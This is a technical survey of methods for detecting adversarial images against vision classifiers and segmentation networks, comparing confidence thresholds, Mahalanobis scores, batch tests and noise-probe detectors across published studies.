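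Certified systems fit the theory closely. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier and a detector together, with a proof of their joint performance. On CIFAR-10, the system had a certified accuracy of 37% against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, counting refused attacks as successes for the defence. The best certified classifier without a detector had 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. Allowing the system to refuse inputs roughly doubled the attack size it could handle, as the factor of two predicts, without the impossible search.

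### Guarantees on sensitivity and guarantees on specificity

A sensitivity guarantee means that the detector flags every successful attack up to size ε. A specificity guarantee means that it refuses no more than a stated share of clean inputs, perhaps none. Either guarantee is easy to meet alone, because a detector can meet the first by flagging every input or the second by flagging none.

As the budget grows, a defender who insists on full sensitivity must raise the margin threshold and accept the resulting FPR. A defender who fixes the FPR keeps the same threshold, and sensitivity then depends on the attacks. With the margin rule, guaranteeing both full sensitivity and the fixed FPR requires nearly all clean margins to exceed cLε. But an image with a margin that wide can't be attacked successfully within the budget, so the classifier would hardly need a detector.

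*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early certified detector, the Certifiable Taboo Trap (CTT). According to Zhang and colleagues, CTT certifies specificity, which means it won't flag clean samples but may miss some attacks.

That description doesn't quite match the original. Shumailov and colleagues claim to guarantee detection of adversarial inputs for certain ℓ∞ sizes, assuming that training and test data have the same distribution, which sounds like a promise about sensitivity. When Zhang and colleagues tested CTT on CIFAR-10, its looser version had an FPR of 6.4% and its stricter version 3.0%. It seems safer to think of CTT as a detector with a low, fixed FPR than as one with a proven FPR of zero.

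Its results do show how much sensitivity can vary at a fixed FPR. Under PGD, the looser version caught 24.3% of attacks at an ℓ2 size of 0.01 and 70.3% at 0.02, while refusing 6.4% of clean images in both tests. Under FGSM, doubling the size from 0.02 to 0.04 slightly reduced its sensitivity, from 95.7% to 93.6%.

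## Experiments with raw confidence as attacks grow stronger

A detector that flags any input with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) below a fixed threshold has the same false-positive rate whatever the attack size, but its sensitivity can rise or fall. An attack that barely succeeds produces a wrong prediction with a low MSP, but perturbing the input further can make the MSP very high.

### Low confidence near the boundary, high confidence beyond it

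With two classes, MSP = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin between the two logits. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 on a clean image, and every 1/255 of attack size shifts that lead by 2 towards the wrong class.

| Attack size | Lead of the right class | Predicted label | MSP |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 4 | right | 0.982 |
| 1/255 | 2 | right | 0.881 |
| 2/255 | 0 | tied | 0.500 |
| 3/255 | −2 | wrong | 0.881 |
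| 4/255 | −4 | wrong | 0.982 |
| 8/255 | −12 | wrong | 0.999994 |

On this image, an attack of size 2/255 erases the correct class's lead over the wrong one, and a larger attack raises confidence in the wrong class. Flagging any confidence below 0.9 catches successful attacks up to a size of about 3.1/255 and misses larger ones. At 4/255, twice the size needed to change the label, the classifier is as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one on the clean image. Above 4/255 it is more confident than it was on the clean image, so the attacked image looks safer to a detector that uses confidence alone.

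The attack size needed to change the predicted class varies from image to image. At 1/255, the attack succeeds only on images with margins below 2, and it can't give the wrong class a lead of more than 2. At 8/255, it succeeds on many more images and can give the wrong class a lead of nearly 16 on some of them. Larger attacks therefore produce more adversarial inputs, and typically more confident ones.

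The type of attack matters because real networks are not linear. If the loss curves, FGSM's single gradient may point the wrong way by the end of a long step, so a larger perturbation doesn't reliably raise confidence. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can make use of a larger perturbation limit. An attack designed to find the smallest successful change stops near the decision boundary.

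In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how close attacked images are to the decision boundary. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ size of 1/255 and kept only the successful attacks. For each attacked image, they divided the predicted class's lead over each rival by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The smallest result is the distance to the nearest boundary in the space of the network's last hidden layer. Of the attacks they compared, FGSM left images closest to the boundary, as the argument about single steps predicts.

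### What PGD does to the maximum softmax probability

Kalita and Singh tested MSP on 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks, including ResNets, VGGs and several smaller designs. They attacked 500 test images per run and used three random seeds per network. The attack was ten steps of PGD, each a quarter of the maximum perturbation, and was not designed to evade the detector.

The table gives the average AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones. The third column is one minus the second. The last column is for the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's last-hidden-layer features lie from those typical of each class, relative to their usual spread.

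| ℓ∞ attack size | Low MSP is suspicious | High MSP is suspicious | Mahalanobis score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.630 | 0.723 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.895 | 0.800 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.977 | 0.875 |

At 8/255, a randomly chosen attacked image had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. Kalita and Singh attribute this to the attack making the model very confident in the wrong class. The energy score, which combines all the logits without turning them into probabilities, had almost the same AUROCs as MSP (0.366, 0.106 and 0.022).

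These AUROCs also limit the sensitivity of a low-confidence threshold. If a detector has sensitivity t at a false-positive rate f, its ROC curve stays at or above t at every higher false-positive rate. The area under the curve (AUROC) is therefore at least t(1 − f), so t is at most AUROC/(1 − f). At a false-positive rate of 5%, the average sensitivity of the MSP detector can't exceed 39% at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 or 2.4% at 8/255. At 8/255, it would flag clean images at least twice as often as attacked ones.

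The AUROCs cover every attacked image, including those the classifier still labelled correctly. Failed attacks can't explain much of the result at the larger attack sizes, because in a separate run on four of the networks, with 20 smaller steps, PGD changed the prediction 98% of the time at 4/255 and almost always at 8/255. More attacks may fail at 2/255, and a failed attack usually leaves the correct label with reduced confidence. The AUROC of 0.370 could therefore be an average over images that crossed the decision boundary and images that didn't.

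MSP is not a bad score in general. On clean images, the same 14 networks had an AUROC of 0.920 when MSP was used to separate wrong predictions from right ones, and few of the more elaborate scores beat it. But adding images attacked at 2/255 to the clean ones cut the AUROC for finding errors to 0.32. Among attacked images alone, on the four networks, it was 0.10 at 4/255 and 0.06 at 8/255, so the few images that the classifier still got right tended to have lower confidence than the ones it got wrong. (With nearly every attack succeeding, those two figures rest on very few correct predictions.)

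A low MSP is a good indicator that the classifier has made an ordinary mistake. PGD causes a different kind of mistake because it optimises the input against the output that MSP summarises. Kalita and Singh's consistency score, computed from mild alterations of each image, did much better than MSP on the same attacks at all three sizes.

### Why not flag high confidence instead?

An AUROC of 0.023 is far more informative than one of 0.5, because the score ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order and reversing it gives an AUROC of 0.977. At 4/255 and 8/255, the reversed MSP would beat the Mahalanobis score. A detector that flagged unusually *high* confidence would also improve as the attack grew.

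If a detector has sensitivity t at a false-positive rate (FPR) of f, its AUROC can be at most ft + (1 − f). An AUROC of 0.977 therefore guarantees a sensitivity of at least 54% at an FPR of 5%, but it guarantees nothing at an FPR of 2%. That AUROC is possible even if every attacked image gets lower confidence than the top 2% of clean images, as long as the attacked images outrank nearly all the other clean ones.

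Those few percent are also the worst clean images to refuse. In one analysis of clean data, Kalita and Singh found about 600 images per run with an MSP of at least 0.90, and only 15 of them were misclassified. A detector that flags high confidence draws its false positives from the top of this group, where the classifier is nearly always right. One that flags low confidence mostly refuses images the classifier gets wrong more often, so its false positives discard fewer correct answers.

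Better training makes the overlap worse. In the same study, a fully trained ResNet-20 had an average confidence of 0.963 on clean CIFAR-10 images, which leaves little room for attacked images to score higher. In 32-bit arithmetic, the MSP also rounds to exactly 1 once a two-class margin reaches about 17, and no threshold can separate images that share that value. Using logits avoids the rounding problem but leaves the clean images that the model classifies most confidently near the top of the ranking.

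A defender could keep the FPR at 5% by flagging the 2.5% of clean images with the lowest confidence and the 2.5% with the highest. This should catch single-step attacks that end near the boundary and some of the long PGD runs, but each threshold has to be more extreme than it would be alone. An attacker can also aim for a confidence between the two thresholds. In the two-class example, an attack size of 3.5/255 gives an MSP of 0.953, which is unremarkable for a clean image. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 doesn't have to use all of it, and can use the Carlini-Wagner attack to set the wrong class's lead directly.

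#### Earlier warnings about confidence

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) used a support vector machine, a standard trained classifier, to detect unusual activation patterns in a network's late layers. Attacks that produced high confidence in the wrong label tended to have more abnormal patterns, which made them easier to detect. Low-confidence attacks were harder to detect this way, but a confidence threshold could reject them. This suggests that confidence is useful for detecting attacks that end near the decision boundary, but that other attacks require a different method.

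Smith and Gal raised a different objection in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018). The entropy of a prediction is high when an image is ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and also when the model had too little similar training data to classify the image reliably. A detector that uses entropy can't distinguish these cases, so it will flag ambiguous clean images.

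They preferred a measure that requires several predictions, from an ensemble of networks or from one network with parts randomly switched off:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If two networks both give two classes 50% each, the entropy of their average prediction is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero, because their outputs match, indicating an ambiguous image. If one network gives the first class 100% and the other gives it 0%, the average and its entropy are the same as before, but the mutual information is also 0.69. A single softmax output can't show this disagreement. Mutual information can still miss a strong attack, because it also falls to zero when every network is confident in the same wrong class.

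### Detectors that improve as attacks grow

The Mahalanobis score became more accurate under the same attacks that made MSP ineffective. This would make sense if larger perturbations push an image's features further from where clean features normally lie. A classifier can be confident in a wrong class when that class scores far above the others, even if the image's features don't resemble those of real members of the class. Two other studies, neither of which used the classifier's confidence, also found that detection improved with attack size.

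#### Trained detectors on cancer images

In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained VGG16 networks to recognise malignancy in lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. They then trained five detectors to tell clean images from attacked ones. Two of them, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, took the image itself as input. The other three, a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM), used features that a DenseNet-121 had extracted from the image. They trained all five on images attacked with the basic iterative method (BIM), a repeated form of FGSM.

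PGD at an ℓ∞ size of 0.004, about 1/255, cut the classifier's accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI. Each pair adds up to roughly 100%, as would happen with two classes if the attack reversed nearly every prediction and so turned the classifier's original mistakes into correct answers. If so, almost all the attacks already changed the label at 0.004, and detection improved at 0.008 for reasons that had little to do with more attacks succeeding.

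These are the detectors' accuracies on the MRI scans, with the result at 0.004 first and at 0.008 second:

| Detector | BIM | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet | 85.8% / 88.4% | 90.0% / 92.2% | 73.3% / 89.1% |
| DenseNet | 75.8% / 91.7% | 80.5% / 93.5% | 90.0% / 94.4% |
| SVM | 81.3% / 84.1% | 83.9% / 84.1% | 84.1% / 84.1% |
| Random forest | 70.9% / 97.9% | 86.9% / 97.9% | 96.5% / 97.9% |
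| Logistic regression | 87.0% / 95.3% | 93.9% / 95.3% | 95.1% / 95.3% |

Doubling the attack size never made detection worse and often made it much better. The same was true for the CT scans and mammograms, although detection on the ResNet was already at or near 100% for both.

Joel and colleagues didn't fix the false-positive rate (FPR) or report it separately. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The FPR can still be estimated from the repeated values in the table. The SVM's accuracy stops rising at 84.1% for every attack, and the most likely reason is that it was by then detecting every attacked image, so its only errors were clean images it flagged. Its FPR would then be about 32%. The same reasoning gives about 9% for logistic regression and 4% for the random forest.

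The ResNet seems to have erred mainly by missing attacks, whereas the other detector flagged too many clean images. Joel and colleagues also used the ResNet to screen images before classification, and counted any clean image it wrongly excluded as an error by the system. On MRI scans attacked with BIM at 0.004, the system's accuracy was 74.07%. This is consistent with the ResNet's detection accuracy of 85.8% if it excluded almost no clean images and missed about 28% of attacks. The ResNet's false-positive rate could therefore have been close to zero and the other detector's about 32%, even though their pooled accuracies were within a few points of each other.

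Detectors trained on smaller attacks were better at catching small attacks, but when the training attacks became too small, the detectors couldn't learn to tell attacked images from clean ones. Joel and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the attacks most likely to go undetected also do the least harm to the classifier, but this reassurance is limited because accuracy had already fallen so far at 0.004. They also note that attacked medical images tend to be easier to detect than attacked everyday photographs, so the high figures may not carry over to datasets like CIFAR-10.

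#### Testing images in batches

USAD avoids training on attacks and sets its false-alarm rate explicitly, but it judges a batch of images rather than a single one. It compares, say, 50 incoming images with a reference set of clean ones and asks whether both came from the same distribution. It uses the features in the classifier's last hidden layer and combines two measurements:

- The variance discrepancy is the difference in how widely the two sets' features are spread.
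- The covariance discrepancy compares how the features react when the detector adds slight random noise to each image. Zhou and colleagues used 200 noisy copies per image.

The threshold comes from a permutation test. The detector pools the two sets, splits them at random 100 times and recomputes the combined measurement each time. If both sets are clean, the real split should look like any of the random ones. The detector flags the batch only when the real split's measurement exceeds the 95th percentile of the random splits, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, whatever the attack. In one test, USAD flagged 3.8% of entirely clean batches.

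The next table shows the share of fully adversarial batches of 50 that USAD flagged, again counting only images that fooled the classifier.

| ℓ∞ attack size | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 81.0% | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| 2/255 | 92.5% | 84.2% | 81.3% | 31.2% |
| 3/255 | 100% | 85.8% | 93.3% | 62.0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
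| 5/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At attack sizes from 6/255 to 8/255, USAD flagged at least 99.9% of batches in all four settings. Because the test holds the false-alarm rate at 5% throughout, this is the clearest evidence in these studies that a detector can become more sensitive as attacks grow larger without raising more false alarms.

The individual measurements were less dependable. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the variance discrepancy flagged 53.3% of FGSM batches at 1/255 and 81.1% at 3/255, but only 64.3% at 8/255. The other measurement flagged all of these batches, so the combination did too. A larger attack changes the features more but doesn't necessarily spread them out more.

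Pooling also makes the task easier than judging images one at a time, because a shift too small to notice in one image can become obvious across 50. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to batches, so each false alarm affects 50 clean images. When Zhou and colleagues filled 80% of each batch with clean images, USAD's detection rate under PGD at 4/255 dropped from 100% to 35%. The test also responds to any change in the distribution it measures, so a batch of harmless images from a new source could set it off.

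Knowing the detector helps an attacker here as well. Zhou and colleagues modified PGD to reduce the measured discrepancy while still fooling the classifier. With batches of ten at 4/255, the variance discrepancy's detection rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and USAD's fell to 81.8%. With batches of 30 or more, USAD still detected every attack.

### Confidence thresholds in segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, which a self-driving car needs to tell road from pavement. A confidence detector can therefore average thousands of probabilities instead of relying on one.

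Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, tested average entropy as a baseline on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They used SegFormer, a transformer, and five attack sizes from 1 to 16, measured as the root-mean-square change per colour value on the 255-step scale. With all sizes pooled, the AUROC was 0.957 for FGSM and 0.922 for PGD. High entropy, meaning low confidence, was a good sign of attack here, whereas low MSP on CIFAR-10 detected PGD worse than chance.

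The difference may arise because one perturbation has to mislead every pixel at once, which leaves many pixels near a decision boundary even when others are confidently wrong. This could also explain why, under PGD, detection by entropy improved from attack size 1 to size 4 but had worsened by size 16, since the larger attack may have pushed more pixels well past the boundary. Görnhardt and colleagues report this reversal but do not test what caused it.

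Entropy did much worse against the Metzen attack, which is designed to relabel the pixels that the network identified as cars and leave the other labels unchanged. Its pooled AUROC was 0.450, slightly below chance. Most of the image keeps its original labels, so averaging entropy over the whole image dilutes any change at the car pixels. Even at its strongest, the attack left the network with 70.1% of its usual segmentation quality, while PGD left it with 2.7%. The attack is still dangerous because failing to detect a car in a street scene can be serious even if the rest of the image is labeled correctly.

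*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* by Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) also describes flagging inputs when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. But it reports how segmentation quality falls as FGSM attacks grow stronger, which doesn't show how many attacks such a threshold catches.

#### A second signal, and the low-confidence pixels that confuse it

In the main proposal by Görnhardt and colleagues, the network predicts a string of bits for each pixel instead of one score per class. Each class has its own correct string, and any two of these strings differ in exactly half their positions, so the bits contain more information than the label requires. A decoder finds the valid set of class probabilities that best fits the predicted bits. The part it can't fit is the error vector, which measures how inconsistent the bits are with each other. The simplest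 detector averages the size of this error over all pixels.

Clean images can also have large errors, because pixels with low confidence, where the top class is barely ahead of the others, typically have more contradictory bits. Görnhardt and colleagues warn that the simple detector would therefore tend to raise false alarms on clean images with many such pixels. They infer this from the relation between error and confidence, and don't measure a false-positive rate for those images. Their warning is about the error vector, but a detector that averages entropy has the same weakness by construction.

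Their remedy is to judge each pixel against others with similar confidence. A small network learns from clean images how large an error to expect, given a pixel's top probability and entropy. Specifically, it predicts the level that 85% of such pixels stay below, and the detector's score is the share of pixels that exceed it. A clean image with many uncertain pixels should then score about the same as any other clean image. The AUROCs of this corrected score on Cityscapes were:

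| Attack size | FGSM | PGD | Metzen |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.613 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.992 | 0.696 |
| 4 | 0.937 | 0.999 | 0.801 |
| 8 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.877 |
| 16 | 0.964 | 0.919 | 0.919 |

Detection of FGSM and Metzen attacks improved steadily with attack size, while detection of PGD attacks peaked at size 4, as it had with entropy. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, the detector caught 79.3% of FGSM, 82.5% of PGD and 31.9% of Metzen attacks across all sizes.

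The correction for low-confidence pixels helps with some networks and datasets but not others. Over all attacks and two kinds of random noise, it raised SegFormer's AUROC on Cityscapes from 0.771 to 0.802. With DeepLabv3+, a convolutional network, it made almost no difference (0.804 and 0.807). On BDD100K, another set of driving scenes, the simple error score did better than the corrected one with DeepLabv3+ (0.709 against 0.648), although the results varied a lot between training runs. This suggests that uncertain pixels are not the main source of false alarms in every setting.

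The drop at large attack sizes did not appear on BDD100K either. With SegFormer, the simple error score's AUROC under PGD rose from 0.577 at size 1 to 0.969 at size 16. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes instead of 19, every detector performed much closer to chance overall, and entropy and the top probability detected FGSM and PGD attacks better than the new scores did. Görnhardt and colleagues suggest that having so many classes makes the network less certain even on clean images, so attacked images are harder to tell apart from them.

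## Experiments in which the detector adds its own noise

PGD can make a classifier assign the wrong label with near-total confidence, but a small further change to the image may remove that confidence. A detector can test for this by running the classifier on the image as received and on a copy with probe noise added, then flagging the image if the two predictions differ too much.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, use the score

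s(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁

where h(x) is the list of class probabilities and η is Gaussian noise. If noise moves a two-class prediction from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.85 and 0.15, the score is 0.10. If it moves the prediction to 0.30 and 0.70, the score is 1.20.

### Why noise moves attacked predictions more

Yu and colleagues picture a natural image as surrounded by small pockets in which the classifier gives a wrong label. A gradient search finds these pockets easily, but random noise rarely lands in one, so the prediction on a clean image tends to stay the same. An attacked image is inside a pocket, and noise can move it out and change the prediction.

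In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska explain the effect differently, arguing that noise drowns out the attack. They added noise of strength 0.03 to an X-ray and to an FGSM perturbation of size 0.01. Compared with their originals, the noisy X-ray scored 0.84 and the noisy perturbation scored 0.14 on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical.

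That can't be the whole explanation, because the noisy image still contains all of the attacker's perturbation. If the classifier were linear, noise would shift the class scores by the same random amount whether or not anyone had attacked the image, and the shifts would average to zero. The method therefore depends on the curvature of real networks, which can make noise push an attacked image in a consistent direction.

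When Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) added noise to attacked CIFAR-10 images in *The Odds are Odd*, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class, although it never became the highest. Attacked images were also slightly further from the nearest decision boundary than clean ones, at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness to a boundary doesn't explain their instability under noise in these tests. Direction seems to matter more, since the true class surrounds the attacked image on most sides.

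Their detector looks for this drift. For the predicted class y and every other class z, it computes the average effect of noise on z's lead:

g(y, z) = average over η of [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

where f gives the logits. It then standardises the result using clean images of class y, and flags the input if any class gains more than its threshold allows. Against PGD at 8/255, this caught between 93.8% and 99.1% of attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks, with FPRs of 0.2% to 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks at 2/255, it caught at least 99.6%, with FPRs of 0.3% to 1.9%. Detection also improved as the attack size increased.

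### How strong should the probe be?

Very weak noise changes no predictions, so the detector catches no attacks. Stronger noise changes the predictions for more attacked images but also for more clean ones, so the defender must either raise the detection threshold or accept more false positives.

Feature squeezing, an early detector of this family, shows the trade-off, although it simplifies the image instead of adding random noise. Xu and colleagues tried five colour depths, from 5 bits per colour value (mild) down to 1 bit (severe). Each threshold below follows their limit of flagging at most 5% of clean images. The score runs from 0 to 2.

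| Bits kept | CIFAR-10 threshold | CIFAR-10 attacks caught | ImageNet threshold | ImageNet attacks caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.330 | 30.9% | 0.353 | 60.6% |
| 4 | 0.793 | 44.6% | 0.800 | 66.4% |
| 3 | 1.782 | 40.9% | 1.442 | 75.1% |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.2% | 1.951 | 29.3% |
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.3% | 1.994 | 8.3% |

Stronger squeezing helps at first, but at 1 or 2 bits it changes many clean predictions almost completely. This pushes the threshold so close to the maximum that hardly any attack can exceed it.

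The kind of probe matters as well as its strength. Kalita and Singh measured how often mild alterations changed the predicted label of clean CIFAR-10 images. JPEG compression changed 21.7% of labels and a 10% increase in brightness changed 2.8%, even though the brightness change moved the images about twice as far in ℓ2 distance. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changed 6.1% of labels on CIFAR-10 but 21.9% on a set of retinal scans, so a noise level that works for one dataset may be far too strong for another.

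Ordinary image processing can also resemble an attack. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that combines several deepfake classifiers' responses to controlled changes in an image. Re-encoding images as JPEGs produced almost the same responses as an attack, with a cosine similarity above 0.92. A website that recompresses its users' uploads could therefore trigger many false alarms.

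### The radiology study

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska applied the noise test to children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned three networks (ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and ViT-B16) to output a number from 0 (healthy) to 1 (diseased). They then attacked the test images with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label.

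The detector adds Gaussian noise eight times and takes the median result. It flags the image if the output has moved towards the other class by more than

θ = 2 · std(t)

where t is the set of changes that noise causes in clean images. If those changes follow a normal distribution around zero, about 2.3% of clean images should exceed the threshold in one given direction, or 4.6% in either direction.

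The average sensitivity over all 36 combinations of network, dataset and attack was 94.8%, at an average FPR of 3.0%. These are the averages over the four attacks, with sensitivity first and FPR second:

| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

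Across individual results, sensitivity ranged from 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal images, to 99.8%, for DeepFool on brain scans, both with ResNet50V2. The FPR ranged from 0.9% to 5.9%. The abstract's figure of 99.8% "accuracy" appears to be the highest of these sensitivities.

The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, which probably made detection easier. Many of the resulting images would lie just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can restore the original label. A PGD attack that continues past that point would be a harder test. The study also doesn't break down its detection rates by attack size, so we can't tell whether the method still works on larger attacks.

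The other choice was to tune the noise to the attack, though a hospital wouldn't know which attack to tune for. The best noise level was 0.01 against DeepFool, but between 0.02 and 0.05 against the other attacks, depending on the network and dataset. Attacks can't affect clean images, so the different noise levels may explain why the FPR for ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays was 1.0% in the DeepFool test and about 3% in the others.

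#### More noise and a higher threshold

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that raising the noise and the threshold together increases both detections and false positives. But raising the threshold alone can only reduce both, so any increase must come from the noise.

An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose noise shifts clean predictions by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and shifts attacked predictions towards the true class by 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Doubling the noise raises the clean standard deviation to 0.10, the average attacked shift to 0.40 and its standard deviation to 0.15. If all the shifts follow normal distributions, the results are:

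| Probe noise | Threshold | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.10 | 84% | 2.3% |
| Original | 0.15 | 69% | 0.1% |
| Doubled | 0.10 | 98% | 16% |
| Doubled | 0.15 | 95% | 6.7% |
| Doubled | 0.20 | 91% | 2.3% |
| Doubled | 0.30 | 75% | 0.1% |

When the noise is doubled from its level in the first row, the result depends on how far the threshold is raised. Raising it to 0.15 increases both the detection rate and the false positive rate, which matches the statement. Raising it to 0.30 reduces both. At 0.20, the threshold given by the study's rule of two standard deviations, the detector catches more attacks at the same false positive rate.

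So the claim holds only if the threshold rises too little to offset the extra noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tried five noise levels but published detection rates only for the best ones, which leaves the claim without supporting data.

#### The images left out

The main results exclude clean images that the network misclassified and attacks that failed to change the label. Excluding failed attacks is reasonable, but it removed many attempts in some tests. FGSM changed 71% of predictions, and DeepFool changed 62.6% on the InceptionV3 networks.

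Leaving out misclassified clean images is harder to justify, because a detector in use would have to handle them too. A second experiment, on chest X-rays with the ResNet-based model, put both groups back. It used a hand-picked threshold and sorted images by how far the original prediction was from the correct answer. Assuming the threshold stayed the same throughout, subtracting the published totals gives a separate result for each group:

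| Error of the original prediction | Images | Attacked versions flagged | Clean versions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.2 | 429 | 98% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 128 | 80% | 7.0% |
| Above 0.5 (already wrong) | 67 | 22% | 2.4% |
| All images | 624 | 86% | 3.0% |

The misclassified images barely affect the FPR here. Including them lowers the detection rate, but this is a harsh measure because an attacker gains nothing by attacking an image the network already gets wrong.

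The middle row is more worrying. When the network was right but unsure, the detector missed a fifth of the attacked versions and flagged clean images almost four times as often as when the network was confident. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska suggest that a medical system could act only on confident predictions, the group behind the 98% figure, but that would leave 31% of these X-rays for someone else to read. They also selected the confident group using the correct diagnosis and the image from before the attack, and a hospital would have neither.

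### Six mild alterations instead of one

Besides rotation, blur and JPEG compression, the consistency score of Kalita and Singh uses slight Gaussian noise and 10% increases in brightness and contrast. If S is the share of the six copies that keep the original label and D is the average change in MSP, the score is

C = 0.5 · S + 0.5 · (1 − D)

An image that keeps its label in five of the six copies, with an average MSP change of 0.08, scores 0.88. The detector treats low scores as suspicious.

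Kalita and Singh tested it on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks and PGD attacks on which MSP had failed. The table gives the AUROC for the full score, for a version that uses only the noise probe, and for a measure of how far the six alterations move the features in the network's last hidden layer.

| ℓ∞ attack size | All six alterations | Gaussian noise only | Movement of features |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
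| 2/255 | 0.829 | 0.583 | 0.914 |
| 4/255 | 0.800 | 0.224 | 0.936 |
| 8/255 | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.888 |

The full score declined steadily as the attacks grew, though it still beat MSP in every run. The noise-only version did almost as badly as MSP. For attacks of size 8/255, noise disturbed predictions on attacked inputs less than those on clean inputs.

This seems to contradict the results of Roth and colleagues, whose noise test caught nearly all PGD attacks of the same size. One likely reason for the difference is that they measured logits, whereas the consistency score uses labels and probabilities. In a two-class problem, if noise cuts the wrong class's logit lead from 15 to 10, the MSP falls only from 0.9999997 to 0.99995. The strong results for feature movement also support this explanation. The noise was also weak, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 steps on the 255-step scale,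 and stronger noise might have worked better.

On clean data, the consistency score was worse than MSP at finding the classifier's mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.819 compared with MSP's 0.876 on convolutional networks with frozen features, and 0.904 compared with 0.920 on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

Kalita and Singh explain this with a version of the margin bound. If an alteration moves the logits by a distance d, it can change the label only when the original margin is at most √2 · d. Consistency therefore adds information only if right and wrong predictions with the same margin move by different amounts. On clean images, they barely did. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement identified errors with an AUROC of 0.515. Making all six alterations stronger reduced the score's AUROC for clean errors from 0.903 to 0.755.

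Many of the clean images the detector rejects will therefore have small margins, and MSP could have identified them with a single run of the classifier. The extra runs are worthwhile only if attacks are a real concern.

### Feature squeezing against larger attacks

Feature squeezing's overall detection rate on CIFAR-10 doesn't show how much the rate varied between attacks. The detector caught at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, 55% of BIM attacks and 21% of FGSM attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that the detector missed BIM and FGSM attacks because they make larger changes, which mild squeezing can't undo.

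Their own measurements don't fully support this. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.012 to 0.014 for the ℓ∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and was 0.008 for BIM, yet feature squeezing caught far more of the Carlini-Wagner images. The Carlini-Wagner attack removes any change it doesn't need, so its images may be easier to disrupt than BIM's even when the changes to them are larger.

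Comparing different sizes of the same attack is a fairer test. *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with four attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Of the three detectors below, feature squeezing and the detection filter alter the image. The filter flags an image if smoothing it and making its colours coarser changes its label. The third detector uses the Mahalanobis score and doesn't alter the image. Each cell gives accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images at attack sizes of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

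| Attack | Feature squeezing | Detection filter | Mahalanobis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BIM | 53.8 / 50.2 / 50.0% | 67.5 / 60.7 / 47.9% | 73.2 / 73.6 / 74.5% |
| MI-FGSM (BIM with momentum) | 52.2 / 48.6 / 47.7% | 63.3 / 50.9 / 39.7% | 73.7 / 74.3 / 71.0% |
| SINI-FGSM (a further variant) | 69.8 / 52.0 / 49.3% | 68.5 / 52.8 / 41.9% | 73.7 / 73.6 / 71.8% |
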